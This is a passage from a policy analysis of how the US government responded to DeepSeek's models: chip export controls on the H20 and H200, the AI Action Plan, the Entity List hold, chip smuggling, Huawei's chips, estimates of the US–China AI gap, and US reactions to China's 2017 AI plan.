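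Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing wanted to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei chips, while others may have been holding out for Blackwell chips or obtaining better chips by other routes. The January terms would have allowed many more H200s into China than China accepted. Counting only the chips that arrived would therefore make American policy look stricter than it was.

One of those other routes resulted from an American mistake. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that incorporated existing restrictions on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it. According to Feith, this apparently let subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy servers full of Blackwell chips, which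 their parent companies could not buy in China. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence, and in November it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule as part of a new rule on remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The administration left that gap open for a year. If it did so on purpose, it was probably not determined to deny China computing power, but it may just have been careless. Either way, the gap makes the H20 restriction look less like part of a consistent effort to slow Chinese AI.

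### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its main statement of AI policy. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after R1 came out and four days before the market fell. The plan does not mention DeepSeek by name, but it covers three relevant subjects.

**Open models.** The White House wanted the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". It saw geostrategic value in open models because they could become global standards in business and academic research, an argument that R1's success made more persuasive. The plan left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights, but recommended helping start-ups and researchers obtain computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. Several members of Congress wanted to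 keep Chinese models out, whereas the emphasis here was on giving people a good American alternative.

The plan describes denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security. It recommends exploring ways to verify where chips are, working with intelligence agencies to enforce chip controls, and restricting the components of chip-making machines as well as the machines themselves. It also proposes pressuring allies whose companies might replace American suppliers in China.

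This is hard to reconcile with the decision to let Nvidia sell H20s again. The plan's supporters could reply that the H20 was not "advanced" by American standards, which was roughly Lutnick's position. That defence became harder to make in December, when Trump approved sales of the H200. Feith judged that by June 2026 the administration had not carried out the policies on computing power, equipment and allies, though it had begun important negotiations with allies.

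**Evaluation of Chinese models.** The plan directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of their censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. It also called for assessments of rivals' capabilities and of security risks such as hidden backdoors. This part of the plan dealt most directly with what Chinese models could do, and was among the cheapest. CAISI carried it out when it tested DeepSeek in September 2025.

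The Action Plan belongs at step 1 because its recommendations required nothing of companies. Several would have cost American exporters money, but only if BIS had turned them into rules.

The administration treated distillation much the same way. It publicly recognised the problem in a White House memo in April 2026, but Feith told senators two months later that the administration had not acted on it. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made detailed accusations against DeepSeek in a joint advisory that imposed no penalty.

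Companies bore more of the cost of responding. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of model reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged losing revenue and inconveniencing some legitimate users. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Sacks suggested that such defences could make immediate government intervention less necessary.

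### Why DeepSeek is not on the Entity List

The administration nearly penalized DeepSeek itself. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding the company to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others. The Commerce Department held back the listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published on 16 June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that a listing normally follows committee approval.

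The companies on hold included at least 75 in chip production, chip-making equipment and AI models. BIS had added no company to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had been avoiding adding Chinese companies to the list since late 2025. BIS did not directly explain the gap, but said it used "many policy and enforcement tools".

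The official case against DeepSeek rests mainly on a senior State Department official's interview with Reuters in June 2025. The official said DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. As evidence, the official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the People's Liberation Army and related organisations, and had provided technology services to military research institutes. The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network and trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

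The procurement records, despite their number, are limited evidence of DeepSeek's involvement with the army, because the army can download R1 and run it without asking the company. A purchasing notice for a server that runs the model might therefore involve no contact with DeepSeek. A contract under which DeepSeek's own staff worked for a military institute would be much stronger evidence. The official alleged services of that kind but did not publish the contracts.

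These accusations also concern what DeepSeek did with its technology and how it obtained chips. BIS had already listed Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, on similar grounds on 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release. The government was evidently willing to list a Chinese AI company for military links without a shock like R1.

The hold on DeepSeek still applied in mid-October 2026. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the list over distillation by then, despite two months of speculation that the United States might use it. The trade truce also continued, so the administration still had something to lose by adding DeepSeek. On 9 November China suspended its restrictions on certain American companies for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) attributes the extension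 to the latest agreement with Washington.

A similar concern had already led BIS to shelve a broader rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS introduced in 2025, extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one.

Listing DeepSeek would directly cost American suppliers very little, since BIS already requires licences for the advanced chips the company most wants. On that basis, it would be a step 3 measure. Chinese retaliation, particularly over rare earths, would do more harm, and a listing that provoked a new cut in mineral supplies could reach step 4. The administration seems to have thought that listing DeepSeek and the other companies on hold was not worth that risk.

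A listing would also have been harder to trade away than the H20 requirement, because the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove it. In Fearon's terms, this ties the government's hands a little, which may be another reason officials who wanted flexibility in trade talks preferred not to publish the names.

### Does a measure reversed after three months count?

| Measure | Date | Step | Later change |
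|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Sacks's remarks | 27 January 2025 | 1 | – |
| Agency device bans | January to March 2025 | 3 | Congress made a Pentagon ban law |
| H20 licence requirement | April 2025 | 4 | Approval of sales from July |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | 1 | CAISI tested DeepSeek; chip proposals mostly not carried out by June 2026 |
| H20 revenue-sharing deal | August 2025 | None, as it eased a control | Very few sales |
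| H200 approval and rule | December 2025 and January 2026 | None, as it eased a control | $2.4 billion in sales in one quarter, then a halt |
| White House memo on distillation | April 2026 | 1 | Accusations by security agencies in September |
| Entity List decision on DeepSeek | Approved in 2025 | None until published | Still on hold in October 2026 |

The H20 requirement is the only measure here at step 4, so the administration's part of premise 2 depends on how one treats its reversal. The United States did take an expensive step in the months after R1. Nvidia did not automatically get its $4.5 billion back when the requirement was reversed, and a company that has missed a quarter's sales may never recover the customers.

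Premise 2 becomes less useful if the measure is supposed to show how much the administration cared about Chinese AI. One way to see this is to compare what it gained and lost at each point. Call the value it placed on keeping H20s out of China *V*, the cost of lost American sales *S*, and the cost of going without Chinese magnets *M*. If officials weighed only these things, their decisions would imply:

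April: V > S

July: V < S + M

On this reading, the administration was willing to let Nvidia lose billions of dollars, but not to accept a shortage of magnets as well. That would still be a serious response, because governments often give up valuable policies when the consequences get worse.

But Bessent's description of the restriction as a negotiating chip undermines the first inequality. An administration that saw no danger in the H20 could still have blocked it in April to offer it back for magnets, so V could have been zero. Lutnick thought that selling the chip would help the United States by keeping Chinese developers on American technology, which would have given him a reason to approve the sales even without a shortage of magnets.

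Both men spoke after the decision, when they had good reason to present a retreat as a plan. The April measure may well have begun as a sincere attempt to slow Chinese AI and later become a bargaining tool. The later H200 decision makes it harder to believe that slowing China remained the priority, because the administration allowed sales of a far stronger chip and took a quarter of the price.

The H20 requirement was not a costly signal of concern about Chinese AI if a government interested mainly in trade would also have imposed it. Nvidia and its shareholders also bore most of the cost, so the officials who ordered the measure gave up less than the $4.5 billion figure suggests. I would count it as a costly response for the three months it lasted, but as weak evidence that DeepSeek had changed how much the administration would sacrifice to slow Chinese AI.

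## Did the models show that chip export controls had failed?

On 29 January 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi responded to R1 by asking the White House to tighten chip controls. The same day, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers in China were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. A day earlier, Ball had argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025) that R1 exposed weaknesses in American AI policy but did not invalidate the controls. They reached different conclusions from the same model, so its capability did not determine a particular response.

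Part of the disagreement was about what the controls were supposed to do. "Effective" can mean at least four things, and R1 was strong evidence about only one of them:

| What "effective" might mean | What R1 showed in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| China cannot produce any strong model | False |
| Chinese models come out later than they otherwise would | Little. R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but nobody knows when it would have come out without controls |
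| Chinese companies can train fewer large models and serve fewer users | Almost nothing, because one model does not reveal how many others a company could train or run |
| Chinese companies pay more for the same result | Little. R1 was cheap, but better chips might have made it cheaper |

Gregory Allen, a witness at the April 2025 House hearing, defended the controls but wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that they could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts". The officials who wrote the October 2022 rule had hoped for more and, according to Allen's government sources, had expected Chinese customers to get nothing better than Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017.

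### The H800 gap

Critics of the controls claim that DeepSeek built a near-frontier model despite them, that the shortage of chips pushed its engineers to become more efficient, and that Chinese chipmakers gained customers Nvidia could no longer serve. If all three claims are true, the controls failed and also strengthened the industry they targeted.

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 while controls were in force, but it used the H800, a chip the 2022 rule did not cover. According to Allen, officials assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that stayed within one of the rule's two limits. They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia's chips contain spare parts and tiny electrical fuses, which let the company switch off a defective section and still sell the chip. Nvidia turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing fuses to slow its exchange of data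 with other chips, which left its processing power intact. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

The government was slow to fix a problem it had noticed quickly. Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the administration by December 2022. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), an essay first published in The Wire China, dates the discovery to a month after the rule. BIS did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, although not all of this was for AI chips.

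This history makes R1 weaker evidence against the later, stricter rules, because DeepSeek had mostly not yet had to work under them. The original policy still failed for the year it took to repair, because drafting and enforcement are part of an export control.

A prompt ban on the H800 would probably not have prevented V3 either, but would mainly have made it slower and more expensive to build. According to the RAND essay, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. V3 took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, which are close to the H100 in raw speed, so the same run would have taken more than a year on 2,048 H20s. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s, plus more to make up for the capacity that large clusters waste. SemiAnalysis estimates that it had 30,000.

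Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers writing that January, stressed that controls also take time to work, because a company can keep using the chips it already has. According to Allen, DeepSeek's parent High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first rule. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres.

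Supporters of export controls can excuse almost any failure by saying the controls need more time to work. Heim and Huang made this argument too, but they added a condition that made it easier to test. They wrote that the controls would significantly affect Chinese development at the frontier if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

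The H800's slow connections clearly influenced DeepSeek's engineering. Allen agrees that DeepSeek worked on methods suited to that chip because that was the most attractive research it could do.

Some statistical evidence also suggests a wider effect. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards areas that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. They also counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans.

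The difference is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks, and it is hard to attribute to the controls alone. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and language-model projects would have attracted more developers even without the controls. The comparison with Americans partly accounts for this, but Chinese developers had a reason to turn to open models that Americans did not, because OpenAI did not serve mainland China.

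Allen also objects that every leading AI company was already trying to save computing power. High-Flyer had worked on computing efficiency before the controls existed, because fast trading depends on it. He cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued that V3 fit an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be worse than the previous year's leading American models by about a factor of two in computing. Together, these estimates imply that a normal year's progress would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper than those models. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5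 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3, at $5.6 million, was only about five times cheaper. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls, and the fourfold and twofold figures are his own estimates. Even with Epoch's slower rate, though, V3 would be roughly on trend.

Amodei added that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American AI companies. He cited reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, correcting his earlier statements that these were all H100s. If he is right, a shortage of chips cannot explain much of DeepSeek's efficiency, but it also follows that the controls had barely constrained DeepSeek by January 2025. Amodei answered that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027.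 In his view, the controls should be judged by whether China could get that many chips.

DeepSeek also had help from Nvidia, its chip supplier. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP described internal Nvidia records in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the letter, Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the hardware, and Nvidia noted with pride in a report how few H800 hours V3 had needed. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's models as a supported product for its business customers.

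Moolenaar, who signed the letter, concluded that Nvidia had enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier. The passages he quotes do not show how much of the improvement came from Nvidia, and a company focused on sales has reason to claim credit for a customer's success. He also concedes that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist and looked like an ordinary commercial partner. Still, the records weaken the account of V3 as the work of isolated engineers who were forced to be ingenious, and they show that limits on chips do little to restrict the expertise that comes with the chips.

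To show that the controls backfired, critics would need evidence that China gained more from its extra work on efficiency than it lost in computing power, and none of these studies compares the two.

### What Huawei gained and lost

Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's in China, had a commercial interest in seeing Nvidia restricted. On 17 February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that his worries about advanced chips had eased. He said a network of more than 2,000 companies was working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Huawei depends on state support, which gave Ren a reason to sound optimistic.

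According to Allen, Huawei was ready to challenge Nvidia in China before American restrictions cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Beijing had already ordered government agencies to stop using foreign technology. The restrictions therefore gave Huawei more customers but took away its best manufacturer, and Nvidia benefited in the short term.

Huawei then had to rely on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Allen's industry sources said only about 16 of the roughly 80 Huawei AI processors on each silicon wafer worked fully. That is a yield of 20%, compared with roughly 41.5% when TSMC began making comparable Nvidia chips in 2020.

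Huawei also got around the rules. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for companies secretly acting on Huawei's behalf. The Ascend 910C combines two processors, and about a quarter of the units fail during assembly, so two million would yield about 750,000 working chips. Each has around 60% of an H100's performance when running a finished model, so together they would match some 450,000 H100s for that purpose, more than twice the 200,000 in what was then the largest American AI cluster. Huawei would have found it much harder to make them work as one system, and DeepSeek judged the chips unattractive for training.

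By 2026 Huawei had plenty of demand but far less supply. SMIC's shares rose 10% in Hong Kong on the day DeepSeek released its V4 model, Fortune (2026) reported. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips that year, equal to about one week of American production after adjusting for quality. Chinese chipmakers had gained from the controls but had not come close to replacing the supply that the controls cut off. If they replace it in the 2030s, critics of the controls will have a much stronger case.

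### Why efficiency does not cancel an advantage in computing power

Heim and Huang distinguish two effects of a more efficient method. The *access effect* lets a smaller company reach a level of performance that previously required more computing power. The *performance effect* lets a company with more computing power build a better model than it could before. DeepSeek published its methods, so both kinds of company could use them.

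Amodei supplies numbers that can illustrate this. He imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points:

score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(spending in $ millions × efficiency)

Suppose an American company can spend $100 million on a model and a Chinese company $10 million. Then someone discovers a method that makes training ten times as efficient:

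| | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 60% | 40% |
| Only the Chinese company uses it | 60% | 60% |
| Both use it | 80% | 60% |

If the Chinese company keeps the method secret, it catches up with its American rival. Once both companies have the method, the Chinese company has reached its rival's earlier level, but the American company is again 20 points ahead. Someone who compared them only while the method was secret could easily conclude that computing power no longer mattered.

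The example also shows how limited that advantage can be. If a dangerous task requires a score of 60%, both companies can now do it, despite the American lead. Heim and Huang accept that capabilities will spread regardless of the controls. They expect controls to matter most for uses that need a lot of computing power, such as mass surveillance, and less for something a single user can do with one copy of a model.

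A lead in computing power can be converted into a lead in time if both companies improve at the same rate:

years behind = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective computing power)

Allen multiplies Epoch's threefold yearly gain in efficiency by a 4.6-fold yearly gain in computing resources, so effective computing power grows 13.8-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would be about ten and a half months behind. If effective computing power grew only fourfold a year, the same company would be about 20 months behind. The gap in months can therefore shrink when the whole field speeds up, even if the weaker side is as short of chips as before.

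Amodei said R1 came at a temporary "crossover point", when companies had only just begun spending on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains, so many companies could compete. DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 for R1 falls within that range. Amodei expected this to end as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

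### What DeepSeek said about its chip supply

Six months before R1's release, Liang told an interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen treats this as important evidence that the controls worked, as do Heim and Huang.

Liang also said in an interview that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power to achieve the same results. Allen attributes this to the H800 being worse than the H100, but the passage that Heim and Huang quote suggests another explanation for at least half of the gap. Liang reached the figure of four by multiplying two gaps of about a factor of two each. He described one of them as a gap in *data efficiency*, meaning that Chinese developers needed twice as much training data to match foreign results. Export controls did not cause that weakness in methods or data, though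 it made the chip shortage harder to cope with. Not all of the fourfold gap should therefore count as damage from American policy.

Liang's complaint is weak evidence, since a founder loses little by blaming Washington for his difficulties. DeepSeek's conduct is better evidence. After R1 became popular, the service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a lack of computing capacity is far more likely.

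DeepSeek was more open about its limits in April 2026, when it told customers in a note to its V4 announcement that it could supply only limited amounts of the stronger version, V4-Pro, because it was short of high-end computing power. It expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei's new systems arrived in volume later that year. Companies do not usually admit at a product launch that they cannot meet demand, so this statement is more credible than Liang's interview.

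### Smuggled chips

When Nvidia could still sell the H800 legally, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle anything better. According to Allen, large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, a few months after BIS banned the H800, and reporters for *The Information* found eight smuggling networks.

The most serious claims about DeepSeek concern Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report that DeepSeek was using them to develop its next model. Unnamed sources said that the chips first went into data centres in countries where their sale was legal, and that workers took the equipment apart and shipped it to China after server companies inspected the sites. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the scheme "farfetched".

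In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips, but would not say how the government knew about the training or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

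The two accounts agree, though both depend on anonymous sources and the second may draw on the first. If they are true, enforcement failed at least once against a company that Washington was watching closely. They would also suggest that DeepSeek still preferred American chips to Huawei's and went to considerable trouble to get them. Amodei argues that smuggling is limited in scale, because a billion dollars of trade is much easier to hide than a hundred billion. A company might smuggle in enough chips to train one good model and still have far too few to serve hundreds of millions of people.

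### Huawei chips and DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in late April 2026, 16 months after V3. ChinaTalk, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reports that the company suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025 while moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Insiders also described disagreements over the direction of training. ChinaTalk concludes that pressure to prove Chinese chips were viable probably led to the failed run and delayed V4 by months. This fits DeepSeek's earlier assessment. Allen's sources said the company had tested Huawei's software by early 2025 and thought the software would take years to become a realistic alternative.

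Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek finally used to train V4. Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's, while ChinaTalk states that V4 was still trained on Nvidia's. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei said its processors had played a part, but outsiders did not know how large. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms that one important piece of software worked on both companies' chips and made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as standard versions. This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run V4, but not that they were used to train it.

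V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier for V3, its main training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. If DeepSeek's computing had grown at the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Allen cites for the industry, it would have increased nearly eightfold over those 16 months. A developer with easy access to chips would probably have scaled up more, although the calculation ignores later training stages and a company may choose a smaller model for reasons other than a chip shortage.

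A lack of money may explain some of this. 36Kr's sources said DeepSeek had postponed work on generating images and other media because it was short of computing power and cash. In April 2026 it began looking for outside investors, less than two years after Liang said funding was not the problem.

### Estimates of the US–China gap

The most detailed public estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In its evaluation of V4, NIST describes a method borrowed from school examinations, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

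chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The gap varied widely between subjects. The two models tied at 96% in one mathematics competition, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%.

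CAISI described V4's lag of about eight months as the usual gap between the two countries. DeepSeek's own paper puts V4's reasoning three to six months behind.

Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July 2026. It beat the best American models on a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious in *On Kimi K3*, expecting the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated the gap for open models generally.

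By November, expectations had changed again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) linked a possible widening of the gap to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

| Date | Estimate of the Chinese lag | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 7–10 months (Amodei) | DeepSeek V3 |
| Early 2025 | 6–10 months (British institute) | Open models |
| April 2026 | 3–6 months (*DeepSeek-V4*) | V4's reasoning |
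| April 2026 | About 8 months (NIST) | V4 |
| By mid-2026 | 4–7 months (British institute) | Open models |
| July 2026 | A few weeks (Flanders-China) | Kimi K3 |
| July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 months (Mowshowitz) | Kimi K3 |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months (Ahmed) | Outlook for Chinese models |

Most estimates of the American lead fall between four and nine months, and differences in tests explain much of the spread. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of about 3%, but that figure depends heavily on the test. Two models can both score 96% in mathematics but differ greatly in software work. Heim and Huang also point out that American companies keep some of their best models private, so comparisons of published models understate their lead.

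Several factors also affect the size of the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's own chips, talent and data from what it takes from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other means. If distillation moves Chinese models several months forward and a chip shortage holds them several months back, the total gap may barely change even though both effects are large.

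### Which goals the controls met

The controls did not stop China from building strong models. R1 alone proved this, and V4 and Kimi K3 have since confirmed it.

The evidence that the export controls widened the time gap is weak. Chinese models were still behind in late 2026, but none of these estimates includes a comparison with a China that could buy chips freely. Allen thinks such a China might already have overtaken the United States, given its research output and spending before 2022. That is possible, but only an informed guess. The British figures show the gap for open models shrinking, which counts against the expectation that the controls would widen it, although faster progress everywhere could also have shrunk the gap. Heim and Huang's prediction is also partly unresolved, because Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in 2026 and the chips Moonshot used are disputed.

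There is better evidence that a shortage of chips limited how many models China could train and how many people it could serve. DeepSeek restricted its service after both R1 and V4, and Moonshot had to pause subscriptions to Kimi K3. Chinese analysts also acknowledge the problem, even in state media, which have little reason to exaggerate China's disadvantages. In November 2026, the telecommunications expert Xiang Ligang told the state-run *Global Times* that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time", and pointed to the cost of large training clusters. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes him alongside predictions that Chinese chips will handle more of the work of running models.

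American restrictions left Chinese companies short of good chips, and the Chinese government made the shortage worse in the hope of ending China's dependence on foreign suppliers. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back imports of the H200, and pressure to use Huawei's chips appears to have made DeepSeek lose a training run.

The controls almost certainly raised costs for Chinese developers, who had to write software for weaker chips, move models between incompatible systems and, in some cases, pay smugglers. Low prices for customers are consistent with these higher costs, since DeepSeek expected V4-Pro to become much cheaper once it had more chips. The size of the extra cost is unknown. The controls also cost the US money, since Nvidia lost sales.

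## How the United States answered earlier Chinese statements on AI

The United States restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips in October 2022, the year before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, so the rules cannot have been a response to the company. One of the officials who announced them cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which Beijing had declared in its 2017 AI plan. The claim that Washington did little about such declarations (premise 3) fits the first six months after the plan well, but not the five years that followed.

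### The 2017 AI plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these main targets:

| By | China's position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
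| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The sums are targets for the size of industries, not state budgets. One trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. To reach that size by 2030, the core industry would have to grow about 21% a year from its 2020 target, which is fast but not unrealistic for a young technology.

The State Council gave no total for public spending. It told ministries to use existing funds, planned a new set of large research projects, and expected private investors to supply much of the money. Yujia He (2017), in *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future*, found that one of these existing funds, created in 2016, had given 2.8 billion yuan (about $400 million) to smart manufacturing projects in its first year. She also found direct AI funding hard to quantify, so American officials could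 not have worked out from public records how much China was spending to reach its targets.

One of the plan's six main tasks is to integrate military and civilian research more closely. The State Council wanted regular contact between universities, companies and the defence industry, with technology moving in both directions. It wanted AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and what the translators call "military deduction", which probably means war-gaming. But most of the document is about civilian subjects such as factories, farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly, so the military programme does not appear to be its main purpose.

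The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The admission makes the plan a more credible guide to Beijing's intentions, because a government writing mainly to impress foreigners would have had little reason to publish its weaknesses.

Officials soon began to carry out the plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) describes a new implementation office with members from 16 agencies, including three military organisations. The science ministry named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to an AI "national team" and gave each a field to lead. Cities including Shanghai wrote their own plans. In December the industry ministry issued a three-year programme, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*.

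Most of these early steps required few resources. New America points out that none of the four companies' projects was new, and that earlier national campaigns for "big data" and connected devices seemed to have faded. China had begun to act on the plan by February 2018, but Washington still had reason to doubt that it would change much.

### Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo

On 31 October 2018 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the roughly 25 people at the top of the Communist Party. According to the state media report in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), he called faster AI development "an important strategic handhold" for China in global technological competition. He wanted Chinese researchers to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and China to control the most important technologies itself. He also asked for research on AI's legal and ethical problems and for systems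 that were "secure, reliable, and controllable".

Xi was speaking to people who could act on his instructions. The scholar Yiyi Lu has written that leaders use these sessions partly to send signals to lower officials. State media also published a fuller account in Chinese than in English, which suggests that foreigners were not the main audience. An instruction to subordinates is better evidence of a leader's priorities than a boast to a rival, because a leader who misleads his own officials is likely to get the wrong policy. Xi's remarks therefore deserve some weight, even though making them required no sacrifice from him.

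No US measure was clearly a response to Xi's speech. Less than three weeks later, BIS asked for public comments on controlling exports of emerging technologies, including AI, but Congress had already ordered that review in August.

The Politburo held its next study session on AI in April 2025, three months after R1's release. Xi again called for mastery of core technologies, this time naming high-end chips and basic software, as CSET's translation shows.

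### The first six months after the plan

American journalists noticed the plan at once. Axios' headline, *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), was more warlike than anything in the document. The White House was much quieter. In February 2018, Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* article *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* that American AI experts thought the administration had done little to follow up the AI reports the Obama White House had published in 2016. Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, said he was "still waiting on the White House to provide some direction".

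The White House science office had no director and had four other senior vacancies. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, was running the office and insisted that concerns about the administration's approach were unfounded.

The administration had given AI some attention. In its National Security Strategy of December 2017, it described the technology as progressing rapidly but expected private companies to do most of the research. According to the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET, the administration also used the strategy to criticise China over its investments in AI and its theft of American intellectual property. In the passage the outlet quotes, the administration accused China of using AI to rate its citizens' loyalty but did not criticise its ambition for 2030.

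Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company Alphabet and a Pentagon advisory board, took the ambition literally. Describing the plan in November 2017, he said, "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI." He thought Beijing was on schedule and that the United States needed a national effort like the one after Sputnik. Schmidt had a professional interest in drawing attention to AI, but his reaction shows that at least one influential adviser took China seriously without needing a demonstration of its abilities.

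The comparison covers the six months after the plan's release, from 20 July 2017 to 20 January 2018, and the six months after R1's release, from 20 January to 20 July 2025.

| Step | Six months after the 2017 plan | Six months after R1 |
|---|---|---|
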